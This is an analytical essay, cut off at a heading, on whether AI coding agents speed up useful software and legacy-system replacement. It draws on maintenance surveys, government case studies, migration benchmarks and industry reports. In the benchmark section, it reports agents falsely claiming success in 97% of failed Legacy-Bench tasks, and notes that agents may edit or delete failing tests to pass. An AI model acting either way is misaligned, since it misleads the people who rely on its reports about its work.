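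The Craft project shows that an app can attract attention before it is good enough to use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes how Craft's authors and their coding agents set out to copy twelve major products, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. In twelve days the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and more than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or asked for changes. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is 50% ready for real work.

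New apps may also have few users because people are slow to discover them. Many new developers contact MacStories only after they have released an app, and their apps rarely have any reviews. *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, a study of the early smartphone market, argued that the difficulty of matching developers with customers was already slowing innovation, and the published version found that a small number of apps accounted for most downloads and use. If discovery is the problem, some of the apps released in 2025 should find more users later. Demirer and colleagues got similar results with periods other than three months, but their data end in spring 2026, too early to follow most of these apps for long.

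People may also have no more time for apps. In that case, even good new apps would mostly take users from one another, and doubling the number of apps would halve the average number of users per app. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish this explanation from low quality. An app store could test it by promoting a random selection of new apps. If people who installed them kept them as often as they keep older apps, low quality would not be the main problem. The answer matters because better coding agents may produce better apps but can't give people more time to use them.

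Finally, counts of downloads and ratings may miss some of the benefits. MacStories has noticed experienced developers updating their existing apps more often, which improves software people already have without adding new apps to the count. People are also spending more. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6% in a year, to $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But AI apps drove much of that growth, and people pay for those mainly because of the models behind them. Revenue from games fell 4.5%, so the total for all apps rose only about 5%.

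All four explanations could be partly right, and none fits the idea that slow coding was the main thing keeping useful apps from the public. Many more people can now publish an app, but so far the public as a whole uses new apps about as much as before.

### Software that no store counts

People who build tools for themselves avoid most of these problems. They already know what they want, they find out within minutes whether the tool works, they can delete it if it doesn't, and they don't need anyone else to discover it. If faster coding can make up for weak product judgement, it is most likely to do so with these tools. Most of them would not appear in app stores or public GitHub data.

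Much of this is work that people would otherwise have skipped, like some of the pull requests from METR's staff. Such work has some value, but less than the value of the time it would previously have taken. If a researcher spends an hour building a dashboard that she would not have spent two days building by hand, it is worth less than two days of her time, but at least an hour if she is right to build it. Counting it as two days saved would overstate the benefit, but it would also be wrong to leave it out because nobody downloads it.

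Surveys suggest that these tools are common. Malo and colleagues report on the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, in which 13,338 developers described the software they build in-house. About 77% build small scripts and 63% build internal tools for their team, but only 19% said they were replacing a paid product. Most of this software seems to meet needs that no paid product fully met. However, developers chose whether to answer, and the question was not limited to tools built with AI.

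In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. This figure includes respondents whose organisation skipped only one small purchase, and McKinsey did not check whether the replacements worked.

US national accounts do not yet show a shift toward software that firms build for themselves. In-house software fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure would not change if the same developers built three times as much for the same pay. This makes the accounts weak evidence against a boom in internal tools. The data also end before the release of the strongest agents of 2026.

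Whether a company should build a tool depends on more than the coding. Malo and colleagues compare the full cost of buying a tool with the full cost of building one. The cost of buying includes the price, setup, administration and being tied to a vendor. The cost of building includes writing and checking the tool, moving data into it, running and maintaining it, and the expected cost of failures. One team at the software company Lucid built a tool for researching customer accounts instead of buying one, and reported usage charges, code review, security work and uncertainty about who would maintain it.

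This invented example counts only price, coding and upkeep. A company can buy a product for $200 a month, or $7,200 over three years. A developer who costs $600 a day would need twenty days to write a replacement by hand and two days a year to maintain it, for a three-year total of $15,600. With an agent, she writes it in two days and the total falls to $4,800, so building is cheaper than buying. But if the replacement needs four days of upkeep a year instead of two, the total rises to $8,400 and buying is cheaper.

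## What legacy systems cost and why replacing them is hard

The tool in that example had to last only three years, but some software is used for decades. The US Department of Defense still depends on a 60-year-old system, according to *Information Technology* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. People who doubt that faster coding matters often cite such systems and say that maintenance takes 60% to 80% of software spending. Some of these percentages are sound, but they measure different things, and much of the work they count as maintenance produces new features.

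### How researchers counted maintenance

Many of the percentages go back to two surveys by Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson of the University of California, Los Angeles. In the first, reported in *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978), 69 of 120 organisations completed a questionnaire. They spent 48% of their labour hours on maintenance and 46% on new systems. The second survey, published as a book in 1980, covered 487 data-processing departments. *Estimating Software Maintenance* (Mukhija, 2003) gives the result as 49% maintenance, 43% development and 8% other work.

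The surveys called fault repair corrective maintenance, work to keep up with changed surroundings adaptive, and improvements, including new features, perfective. DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* gives the breakdown from the book:

| Type | Work | Share of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Emergency fixes | 12.4% |
| Corrective | Routine debugging | 9.3% |
| Adaptive | Changes to data inputs and files | 17.4% |
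| Adaptive | Changes to hardware and system software | 6.2% |
| Perfective | Enhancements for users | 41.8% |
| Perfective | Better documentation | 5.5% |
| Perfective | Faster or leaner code | 4.0% |
| Other | | 3.4% |

Enhancements for users were by far the largest maintenance item. If maintenance took 49% of a department's time, about 20 points went on enhancements and about 29 on upkeep. Counting both enhancements and the 43% spent on new systems, these departments spent nearly two-thirds of their time on new functions, though some of the new systems only replaced old ones. A department that keeps improving a popular system for twenty years will report a high maintenance share even if it wastes no time.

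GAO's *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs* (1981) found much the same in the US government. At 15 sites its auditors visited, programmers spent 66% of their time on maintenance, and 61% of that work changed what the software did. Sites that only filled in a questionnaire reported spending 53% of programmers' time on maintenance. GAO suspected that some of them had counted changes requested by users as development, and this difference in definition may explain much of the gap.

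None of the 15 sites had an accounting system that recorded what maintenance cost. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, Jin and colleagues, 2003) points out that only half of the 69 managers in Lientz and Swanson's first survey claimed to have reasonably accurate data on maintenance. Schach and colleagues instead examined the code of three products, including the Linux kernel, and classified more than half the changes as corrective, compared with 17% in the survey.

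That doesn't settle the matter, because Schach and colleagues counted changes and the managers estimated time. Counting a one-line fix the same as a large new feature could easily make corrective work look bigger than it is. An operating system kernel may also need a different mix of work from a payroll program. The total for maintenance is probably more reliable than the split between types, since a manager is more likely to know who works on old systems than why they make each change.

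Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, compared surveys of Norwegian organisations over twenty years. Their "upkeep" is broader than the term used so far, because it includes new systems that only replace old ones:

| Share of development and maintenance work | 1993 | 1998 | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All maintenance | 59% | 73% | 66% | 66% | 73% |
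| Upkeep and replacement systems | 44% | 62% | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| New functions | 56% | 38% | 39% | 36% | 35% |

The 1998 figures include preparations for the year 2000, when programs that stored years as two digits might fail. But upkeep never fell back to its 1993 level. Meanwhile, programmers moved to Java and other newer languages, and the share of systems written in COBOL, a business language from 1959, fell from 49% in 1993 to under 1% in 2003.

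A steady maintenance share doesn't show that better coding tools fail to help with upkeep. If the new tools had made upkeep and new work both twice as fast, the organisations could have produced twice as much of each with the shares unchanged. Outsourcing also affects the share. *A Study of Distribution of IT-work in Norwegian Organizations* reports that organisations outsourced much of their development but kept maintenance in-house, which raises the maintenance share among the staff who remain.

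### Where 60% to 80% comes from

The high figures are older than the surveys. Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins mention "rough estimates" of 75% to 80% that people were already using, but their own data gave 48%. Later writers also misdescribed what the surveys had measured. A lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Software evolution is costly* credits Lientz and Swanson with the claim that maintenance makes up roughly 60% of a program's lifetime cost, but they measured how departments divided their staff's time among all their programs.

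*Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists many of the commonly cited figures with their sources. Eight to Late's *Maintenance matters* (2009) quotes another popular one from Robert Glass's book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*.

| Figure | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | Programming resources | Rough estimates made before 1978 |
| 48–49% | Staff time | Lientz and Swanson's surveys |
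| 60–75% | Costs over ten years | Two companies and two US Air Force systems, in a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm |
| 60–70% | Budgets of computing departments | Business magazines, 1988 and 1990 |
| 40–80%, average 60% | Software costs | Glass's rule of thumb |
| Over 90% | Total software costs | Computing magazines, 1990 and 2000 |

The claim that maintenance takes half or more of programmers' time is well supported, at least for organisations that run many systems of their own. Several surveys also support a share of 60% to 75% when only development and maintenance work is counted. The claim of over 90% has the least support. No figure in the table shows that the typical program costs more to maintain than to write.

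Maintaining software may well cost less than developing it. The Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) uses data on the costs and lifetimes of IBM mainframe software, and estimates that maintenance costs 0.81 times as much as development on average. That would make maintenance about 45% of the total. Most programs are retired early, but the ones people see are the few that survive and need maintenance for decades.

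Suppose a company writes ten programs for $100,000 each and pays $15,000 a year to maintain each one. It retires eight of them after two years and keeps two for twenty. Total maintenance costs $840,000, less than the $1 million spent on development. But a researcher who visits in the tenth year will find only the two remaining programs, each of which has already cost $150,000 to maintain. Like this example, the IBM estimate assumes that maintenance costs the same every year. The blog's author calls this assumption the weak point of the analysis.

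The most important figure for AI is the share of development and maintenance work spent on upkeep alone, excluding new features and replacement systems. This share was about 31% in Lientz and Swanson's second survey and about 49% in Norway in 2013. If AI made everything except upkeep instantaneous, Amdahl's law would allow the Norwegian organisations to do about twice as much, a much looser limit than the 80% figure suggests.

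### Old systems in government

According to GAO, the US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of that on operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO is the firmest source for an 80% figure, but the figure covers running equipment as well as changing programs, so it is weak evidence of how programmers spend their time.

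For its 2025 report, GAO asked 24 agencies to each name the three old systems they most needed to modernise, scored the 69 systems named, and identified the worst 11. These are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages and seven have known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two systems use COBOL and assembly language (instructions close to the machine's own), and fewer and fewer people can maintain them.

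GAO drew up a similar list of ten systems in 2019. FedScoop reports that by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. A shortage of programmers can't fully explain the delay, because only three of the 11 systems on the new list had a plan with milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what to do with the old system. Two, including the 60-year-old one, had no plan.

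Agencies often struggle even after they start replacing old systems. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT Are Years Behind Schedule* examined 16 critical purchases, most of them meant to replace or modernise such systems, and found many at high risk of security problems, technical trouble or overspending.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that 28% of UK central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. Individual organisations ranged from 10% to 60%. These figures are uncertain because about 15% of those surveyed could not estimate how much legacy technology they had. One well-known legacy system, the Police National Computer, dates from 1974. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counts 11 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years, all of which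 included attempts to deal with legacy systems.

The review reports that bodies such as the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England spend as much as 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep. Heavily regulated private companies spend 67% to 70%, and the organisations that are best with technology still spend about 60%. So government's poor care of its systems perhaps accounts for a quarter of the budget at most, and the rest of the upkeep spending seems to be normal for any organisation that runs such systems.

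Maintaining a legacy system often costs three or four times as much as maintaining a modern equivalent, so replacing it should save money eventually. Yet half of those surveyed said money budgeted for fixing legacy systems was frequently spent on something else. The agency that licenses drivers, for example, had to move funds to cover new policy on electric vehicles. Half of the government's recruitment campaigns for digital staff also failed in 2024. Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026) reports a think tank's complaint that governments of every party have invested too little.

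### Why old software resists change

Meir Lehman studied successive versions of IBM's OS/360 operating system and proposed a set of "laws" to describe how software ages. The first is that software in real use must keep changing or become less and less useful. One reason, the University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* explains, is that software changes the work around it. For example, once help-desk staff can hide tickets until a chosen date, their managers will want to know how many are hidden. The second law is that complexity grows with age unless people work to reduce it. Lehman therefore wanted developers to keep the cost of a change low from the start and limit its later growth, according to a passage quoted in *Software evolution*.

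Two of Lehman's other laws bear more directly on coding speed. He held that the rate of effective work on a large system stays roughly constant over its life, almost regardless of resources, and that a system can grow only as fast as the people involved can stay familiar with it. If both are right, a coding agent would hardly speed up the growth of a mature system, because people would still need time to absorb each release.

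The evidence for these two laws is thin. Lehman had data on only a few systems, and in 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the Linux kernel was growing faster and faster, which neither law predicts. Much of the growth was in device drivers, which let the kernel work with particular hardware. A programmer can write a driver for one network card without knowing how the driver for another works. Familiarity may therefore limit growth only in code whose parts depend heavily on each other.

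Familiarity is so hard to acquire partly because some of it cannot be written down, as Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building*. For Naur, the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, an understanding of how the program relates to the real-world problem, why each part is as it is, and how the program could cope with new demands. In Naur's sense, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently when someone asks for a change.

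Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler's design and added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. The first group noticed at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

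This is one anecdote, and programmers do sometimes take over code from strangers successfully. But Naur went further and called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. He recommended that a new team usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Following that advice was expensive in 1985. Cheap coding makes it easier, but the new team still has to build its own theory.

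The hardest part to recover is often a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose a client of the help-desk company signed a contract in 2011 requiring that its tickets never stay hidden for more than three days. A developer added one line of code for this client and has since left. The line looks like a mistake to the person writing the replacement. If she leaves it out, every test still passes, but the client's tickets go unanswered.

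Other systems may also depend on what the old one does, including its faults. If the monthly report has always counted hidden tickets twice, the finance department may have been halving the number for years, and fixing the fault without telling them would make their figures wrong. In the UK, officials who process online Pension Credit applications have to type the same information into several separate legacy systems, so replacing any one of them affects the others.

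Replacing a legacy system also means moving its data. Fields change meaning over decades, and staff find undocumented uses for them, such as entering 1 January 1900 when they don't know someone's date of birth. The new system may treat that placeholder as a real date. The safest check is to run both systems on the same cases for a while and investigate every difference, but that requires paying for two systems and keeping their data in sync.

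### Four replacements

In 2001 the FBI hired SAIC to build the Virtual Case File, a replacement for its old system for managing investigations. SAIC delivered the software in December 2003, but the FBI refused to accept it and abandoned the project in 2005, after spending about $170 million. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed requirements that were poorly defined and kept changing, a contract that gave the FBI little control, and constant turnover among managers.

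SAIC's code had faults too, but slow coding wasn't the main problem, since the contractor delivered a great deal of code that the FBI couldn't use. Early prototypes, which Brooks recommended, might have shown much sooner that the FBI and SAIC disagreed about what the system should do, and faster coding would have made the prototypes easier to build.

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers off a system it rented from its former owner and onto one built by its new owner's technology company. The customers' data transferred correctly, but the new platform failed immediately. Many people couldn't use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that the bank had moved nearly everyone in one go onto a platform that was not ready. TSB had load-tested only one of its two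 data centres.

Testing and governance were the main causes here, but the speed of development played a part. The software was late, the bank had already missed its first date, and managers ran tests in parallel that they had planned to run in sequence. If an AI tool had helped developers finish the software three months earlier, the bank might have had time to test it properly, but the board might also have chosen an earlier date.

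In 2016, the Canadian government launched Phoenix, a pay system for about 290,000 public servants. It replaced a roughly 40-year-old system and had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules. By June 2017, its unresolved overpayments and underpayments totaled more than 500 million Canadian dollars. The auditor general called the project "an incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. Managers had cancelled a pilot with one department, and they launched Phoenix without testing the whole system or keeping a way to return to the old one.

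The cost of building mattered most in the Phoenix case. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that the system would cost 274 million dollars to build and introduce, but the approved budget was 155 million. The managers removed or postponed functions, including retroactive pay processing, and shortened the schedule rather than ask for more money. If development had cost half as much, they would have had far less reason to make these cuts. But they would still have needed to understand the pay rules, and the budget didn't force them to ignore warnings that the system wasn't ready.

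The FBI's second attempt, Sentinel, went better. The bureau began it in 2006 with a new contractor and planned it in phases. The first phase put a web page in front of the old system instead of replacing it. The phases ran late, and in 2010 the FBI took over most of the work, with a smaller team that built and demonstrated a few functions every two weeks. Sentinel went into use across the bureau in July 2012, more than two years behind the original plan. The inspector general later found that most users thought it had improved the FBI's work, though many had trouble with its search function.

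This is the most useful of the four comparisons because the same organisation failed and then succeeded at much the same task. The second team had fewer programmers, so greater capacity to write code probably doesn't explain its success. It learned from users every two weeks, and the old system kept working in the meantime. But it also had a decade of experience with what agents needed, some of it gained from the first failure.

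Gradual replacement can be quick when the parts are separate. GOV.UK, the UK government's central website, replaced 1,882 websites within three years of its launch in 2012. But those sites mostly provided information, and many of the systems behind them are still in use.

### Does this history apply to AI?

Inquiries are a biased sample because nobody commissions one into a replacement that worked. Investigators also look for bad decisions, so they are more likely to blame a manager than the general cost of programming. Veld and Krogstie's surveys include replacements that never led to an inquiry. In 2013, 60% of the new systems that Norwegian organisations were building were replacements for old ones, and 13% of all their main systems were due for replacement, at an average age of nine years. The survey doesn't record how many of these projects succeeded, but only 12% of the systems in use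 were more than ten years old, so the sixty-year-old systems that nobody has managed to replace are exceptions.

Projects that were never started are missing from the record. When an agency asks for a quote, finds it too high and keeps its COBOL program for another ten years, no inquiry follows, yet the cost of coding probably mattered most in such cases. The Shape of Code's *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026) attributes managers' preference for patching old code to the cost of writing new code and the fear of introducing mistakes. Although the fear of mistakes remains, the blogger thinks coding agents have removed the cost obstacle, so managers will now have to stop developers from rewriting too much.

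In the 1970s, managers at the 69 organisations in the first survey ranked users' demands for enhancements as the biggest factor in maintenance costs and the productivity of maintenance programmers 20th, according to GAO's 1981 report. But they ranked competing demands on their staff's time third, and faster programmers would have eased those. At one federal site, managers approved changes if someone had time to make them, whether or not anyone needed them. Programmers' time was clearly the constraint there, but it is doubtful that more of it would have produced much useful software.

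Companies tried something similar to AI coding on a small scale decades ago, with program generators that produced code from a description of the data, screens and reports. *Easing the Software Maintenance Burden* (1981), a report in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, describes some of them. The chemical company Monsanto cut programming and testing time on one system by 75% to 80%. At Western Carriers Underwriters, a small insurer in California, the only two programmers built over 200 programs with some 500,000 lines of code in a year and a half. The insurer estimated that it would otherwise have needed seven more people.

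Coding had evidently been holding Western Carriers back. Once changes became quick, users asked for so many that the manager introduced a formal approval process to slow them down. Lientz and Swanson thought this pattern was common. In their view, better methods reduced the time spent on faults, but users asked for more enhancements, so total maintenance stayed about the same. The newsletter's examples show that a high maintenance share can accompany a real gain for users. But the newsletter chose satisfied customers, and their software was new, so the examples don't show that generators could have rescued an old system.

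Cheaper coding can make it worthwhile to replace an old system even if coding is a minor part of the project. Suppose an agency pays $1.5 million a year to maintain a system and would pay $0.5 million for a modern one, in line with the threefold difference in the UK review. The replacement costs $10 million: $3 million for coding, $2 million to work out the old system's rules, $2 million for testing, $2 million to move the data and $1 million for training and the switch. The savings on maintenance would cover that in ten years. If AI cut the cost of coding by 90%, the total would fall to $7.3 million and the payback time to just over seven years, so an agency that expects the new system to last eight years would then go ahead. Halving all the other costs instead would save slightly more, bringing the total down to $6.5 million.

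## What AI has done with legacy code so far

In the example of the $10 million replacement, AI made only the coding cheaper. Coding agents can also read old programs and write tests, so they may cut the cost of other steps too. A migration usually has six steps:

| Step | What the team does | What AI has shortened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the rules | Works out what the old system does in every case | Reading and documenting the code |
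| Build comparison tests | Records what the old system produces from many different inputs | Writing the tests and finding inputs that reach rarely used code |
| Translate | Writes the new code | Most of the work on small programs |
| Check | Runs both versions and investigates every difference | Running the tests and fixing obvious faults |
| Move the data | Converts the old records and works out what odd entries mean | Perhaps writing the conversion programs |
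| Switch over | Trains staff, runs both systems for a while and retires the old one | Very little |

The comparison tests make the biggest difference to how useful an agent is. A team replacing a payroll program can run thousands of past pay records through the old program and save the results. The new program must then produce the same payslips to the penny. An agent can run this comparison repeatedly and correct its mistakes before anyone reads the code.

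But the tests cover only the cases somebody included. In the help-desk example, the new program lacks the unwritten three-day limit. A comparison would reveal this only if a test ticket belonged to the client with that contract and had been hidden for more than three days.

Agents can help search for such cases. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Lingamneni (2026) runs a COBOL program and its Java translation side by side on ordinary computers, with simple stand-ins for the surrounding systems. Agents then try different inputs to reach more of the program's branches, the alternative paths the code can take at each decision. When they get stuck, an analyser identifies the condition blocking them.

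Lingamneni tried this on three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The tests reached nearly every branch of the two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in an internal program that resembled production software. The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test. This is a good result for a job that usually takes experts a lot of time, but the 8% of branches that the tests missed in the internal program may well include the rare cases that nobody remembers. The result also depends on the stand-ins behaving like the real systems.

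Even an agent that finds the line about the three-day limit can't tell from the code whether the contract is still in force. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as normal in old codebases, where much of what a developer needs to know exists only in colleagues' memories, other old services and other teams' expectations.

### How well models do on benchmarks

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another language. The model gets the source code but not the tests that decide its score. It has to rewrite 30 open-source command-line tools, written in modern languages, in four other languages each, and ten COBOL systems in Java. A separate check gives zero to any submission that wraps the original program or copies the expected outputs.

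The best score rose from about 55% in July 2026 to 69.83% on October 29, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 led. Its attempts took more than three hours and cost about $46 each, on average. The score is the average share of tests passed, so it is a poor measure of how many programs someone could use. When Vals AI wrote its commentary, apparently before Sonnet 5.5 took the lead, only Claude Fable 5 had fully reproduced any of the modern programs, in 6 of 120 attempts.

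More than twenty models score almost exactly 70% on the COBOL programs, and no model scores higher, even though some of these models are far weaker than others on the modern programs. The COBOL scores are calculated from two scores that Vals AI publishes, one for the modern programs and an overall score in which those programs have three times the weight of the COBOL ones. The models at 70% seem to have passed nearly every test for seven of the COBOL programs and none for the other three, perhaps because something was wrong with the tests for those three.

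About half of the rise in the top score from 55% to 70% comes from replacing a leader that was unusually bad at COBOL. Fable 5, which scored 55% overall, comes out at only about 40% on COBOL, while several models that ranked below it come out at 70%. On the modern programs alone, the score rose from 60% with Fable 5 to 70% with Sonnet 5.5.

Version 1.1 has since replaced this benchmark, with revised tests and a different agent harness (the program that lets a model edit files and run commands). Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* scores Sonnet 5.5 at 86.88% on the new version, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.01% and GPT-6 Astra at 80.58%. Sonnet 5.5 gained 17 points without any change to the model, so comparing scores across the two versions would show progress that didn't happen, and the earlier scores probably understated what the models could do.

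A benchmark from early 2026 gives a much worse impression. Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, tested twelve combinations of model and agent on hundreds of tasks in COBOL, Fortran, Java 7 and three other old languages. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) reports that the combinations solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. Their success rate on bug fixes was about twice their rate on tasks that required new functions, which was about twice their rate on migrations. They rarely succeeded in translating COBOL programs into Java, Rust or C++.

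In 97% of the failures, the agent reported that it had solved the task. If that share also held for the best combination, its reports of success were right only about 43% of the time. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this to COBOL programs going wrong without an obvious error. A faulty Java program often stops and shows the line that caused the error. In one payroll task, a COBOL program ran normally and passed 24 of its 29 tests, but deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125.

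That program would score zero on Legacy-Bench but 83% on a benchmark that averages the share of tests passed. This difference in scoring probably explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. Newer models can't explain the whole gap, because both organisations tested GPT-5.4. It solved about 40% of Factory's tasks, but its implied score on Vals AI's COBOL programs is about 69%. Factory's tasks may also be harder, since many require output that is correct to the last byte so that another old system can read it.

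Factory has an interest in showing that old code is difficult and that Droid handles it best. But its own figures suggest that the choice of agent matters little. With the same model, Droid scored 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher than the model maker's agent.

### Reading old code and writing it

Tchourakov and colleagues found that agents were much better at moving Fortran programs to C++ than at writing new Fortran. They conclude that the agents understood Fortran well enough but had difficulty writing it. Results from LegacyCodeBench, Kalmantic's test of how well models understand 200 real COBOL programs, also suggest that models can understand old languages. Five models scored between 86% and 92%, with GPT-4o, already an old model, scoring lowest. Scores fell by at most 9% from the simplest programs to the most complex.

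A description of legacy code that is 90% right saves a lot of reading, but an agency couldn't rely on it to run payroll. Someone would still have to find the 10% that is wrong, which is one more reason to build comparison tests.

AI models have since become better at writing code in old languages. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* presented two evaluations for languages such as COBOL and Fortran, which offer models fewer examples to learn from. The first, MultiLangBench, tests whether a model can build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a widely used database, from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026). This average may hide weaker results in some languages.

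This figure is sometimes a poor guide to legacy work, because SQLite's intended behavior is public and well documented. OpenAI notes that important business rules in old systems may be recorded only in the code. Its second evaluation, in which a model must translate a COBOL program into another language without changing its behavior, is closer to real legacy work.

Tests can also mislead when the agent can edit them, because an agent told to make all the tests pass may change or delete the ones that fail. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark of real projects that build under Java 8 but not Java 17, therefore puts each migration through three checks in a row. A company that relies on the agent's own report of success doesn't have this protection.

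### Forty thousand lines of Fortran

The most detailed account of a real migration is *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, from the French AI company Mistral in September 2026. It describes Mistral's work for a European energy operator that wanted to move a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. The simulator had 40,000 lines of code and no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

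Short pieces of code are now easy to translate, but Fortran 77 programs are hard to split into such pieces. Their routines share data through COMMON blocks, areas of memory that any routine can access, so one routine can change a value that another depends on. If a programmer misspells a variable's name, the compiler creates a new variable instead of reporting an error.

Mistral illustrates this with a short routine that calculates the gas density in every cell of a grid. The routine takes its values from row IV of a table but never sets IV. Another routine may set it, or IV may be a misspelling, but nobody can tell from these lines alone. The C++ version looks up a row for each cell based on that cell's pressure, which would give different results if the old program used the same row for every cell. The example is probably simplified, but it shows how a translation can look like an improvement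 and still change the results.

The team therefore began by building a way to compare the two programs' numbers. They added routines to the Fortran program that saved its state at chosen points, and built a test framework that loaded the saved values into the C++ version. The operator's engineers identified which intermediate results mattered. In one run the old program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, so the new module had to produce the same number.

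The team then documented the code. They used a program to draw a tree of which routines call which, and assigned more than a hundred agents to describe the routines, starting with those that call no others. Each agent could consult the old PDFs and submitted its description as a pull request. Another agent reviewed the descriptions and scheduled corrections.

The translation took three attempts. In the first, one agent per routine ran unsupervised for a week. The resulting C++ worked, but the team considered it Fortran in a different syntax because COMMON blocks had become global structures and the old jumps between parts of the code remained.

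In the second attempt, planning, coding, testing and reviewing agents worked together on each module. The code was much better, but the agents eventually ran into faults they couldn't fix, and no person was there to help. The third attempt succeeded, with a person running a group of coding, testing and reviewing agents and moving the program over one module at a time.

Agents working unsupervised had produced a working translation in a week, so coding speed was hardly the constraint any more. The remaining work was to prove that the new program gave the right numbers and to make it fit for people to maintain. Agents did much of that too, after people decided what to compare and what counted as good code.

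A new program that must match the old one's numbers also inherits its mistakes. If the simulator had calculated something wrongly since 1985, the C++ version would have had to repeat the error to pass the harness. Matching the old output is usually the right choice during a migration, because it lets the team separate faults in the translation from faults in the original, but someone then has to look for the original faults.

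Mistral sells this kind of work, so it had a strong reason to publicise a success. The 40,000-line figure also measures only how much code moved to C++, not how much time the operator saved compared with a team working by hand, or how much its engineers now trust the new simulator.

Sfiligoi (2026), of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, had a similar experience with a physics program of about 60,000 lines. Moving it from Fortran to C++, which also let it use several processor cores at once, took a few months. Again, tools based on language models were inadequate on their own. Both programs were good candidates for AI because they take in and produce numbers, so a team can run the old and new versions on the same problem and compare the results. They also had no customers waiting for an answer.

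### A Brazilian bank and Cisco

Banks have similar programs called batch jobs. They run on a schedule, often overnight, and turn one set of files into another, for example to produce statements or settle the day's payments. Brazil's largest bank used AI to cut migration time for its mainframe batch systems by up to 70%, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). The bank also said AI sped up project delivery by up to 3.3 times. The two figures are probably the same result, since a job that takes 70% less time is 3.3 times as fast.

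"Up to" means this saving is the bank's best case, and the average could be much smaller. The bank ran every rule that AI extracted through a validation framework and reported that the generated code passed its security and quality checks the first time. Those checks don't necessarily show that customers will get the same results as before.

The 70% figure also covers only batch jobs, which Cognition (2026), a seller of coding agents, estimates make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. If batch jobs take the same share of the time, and the rest goes no faster, a 70% saving on them would shorten the whole migration by 21% to 35%.

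The rest is mostly transactional systems, which respond to people as they use them. When a customer withdraws cash, the program has to check the balance, record the withdrawal and prevent a second one from using the same money a moment later. Its behaviour depends on the database's contents and on what other programs are doing at that moment, so there is no clean file of inputs and outputs to compare. In April 2026, Cognition judged that agents could not yet migrate such systems on their own, though they could help developers read the code. Models have improved a good deal since, but developers still need a safe copy of a live system to test against.

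Cisco, which makes networking equipment, is attempting a much larger project. Its president gave one engineer an unlimited AI budget to find out whether a team of two could rework 98% of the company's legacy code within 24 months, PYMNTS reports. The 98% is only a target so far, and Cisco describes the project as a test. If the team succeeds, it will be strong evidence that writing the new code no longer needs many people, though a count of two engineers would leave out any time other Cisco staff spent reviewing and testing the changes.

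Spotify's experience suggests that this could be a lot of people. The company uses an agent called Honk to make the same kind of change across thousands of repositories, such as when all its teams have to move to a new version of something. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes how the automated pull requests themselves became a bottleneck, and how the company pushed to make its repositories more alike. An agent that can change one repository can more easily change a thousand if they all have the same structure, but a bank with forty years of one-off systems doesn't have that uniformity.

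### What still takes time

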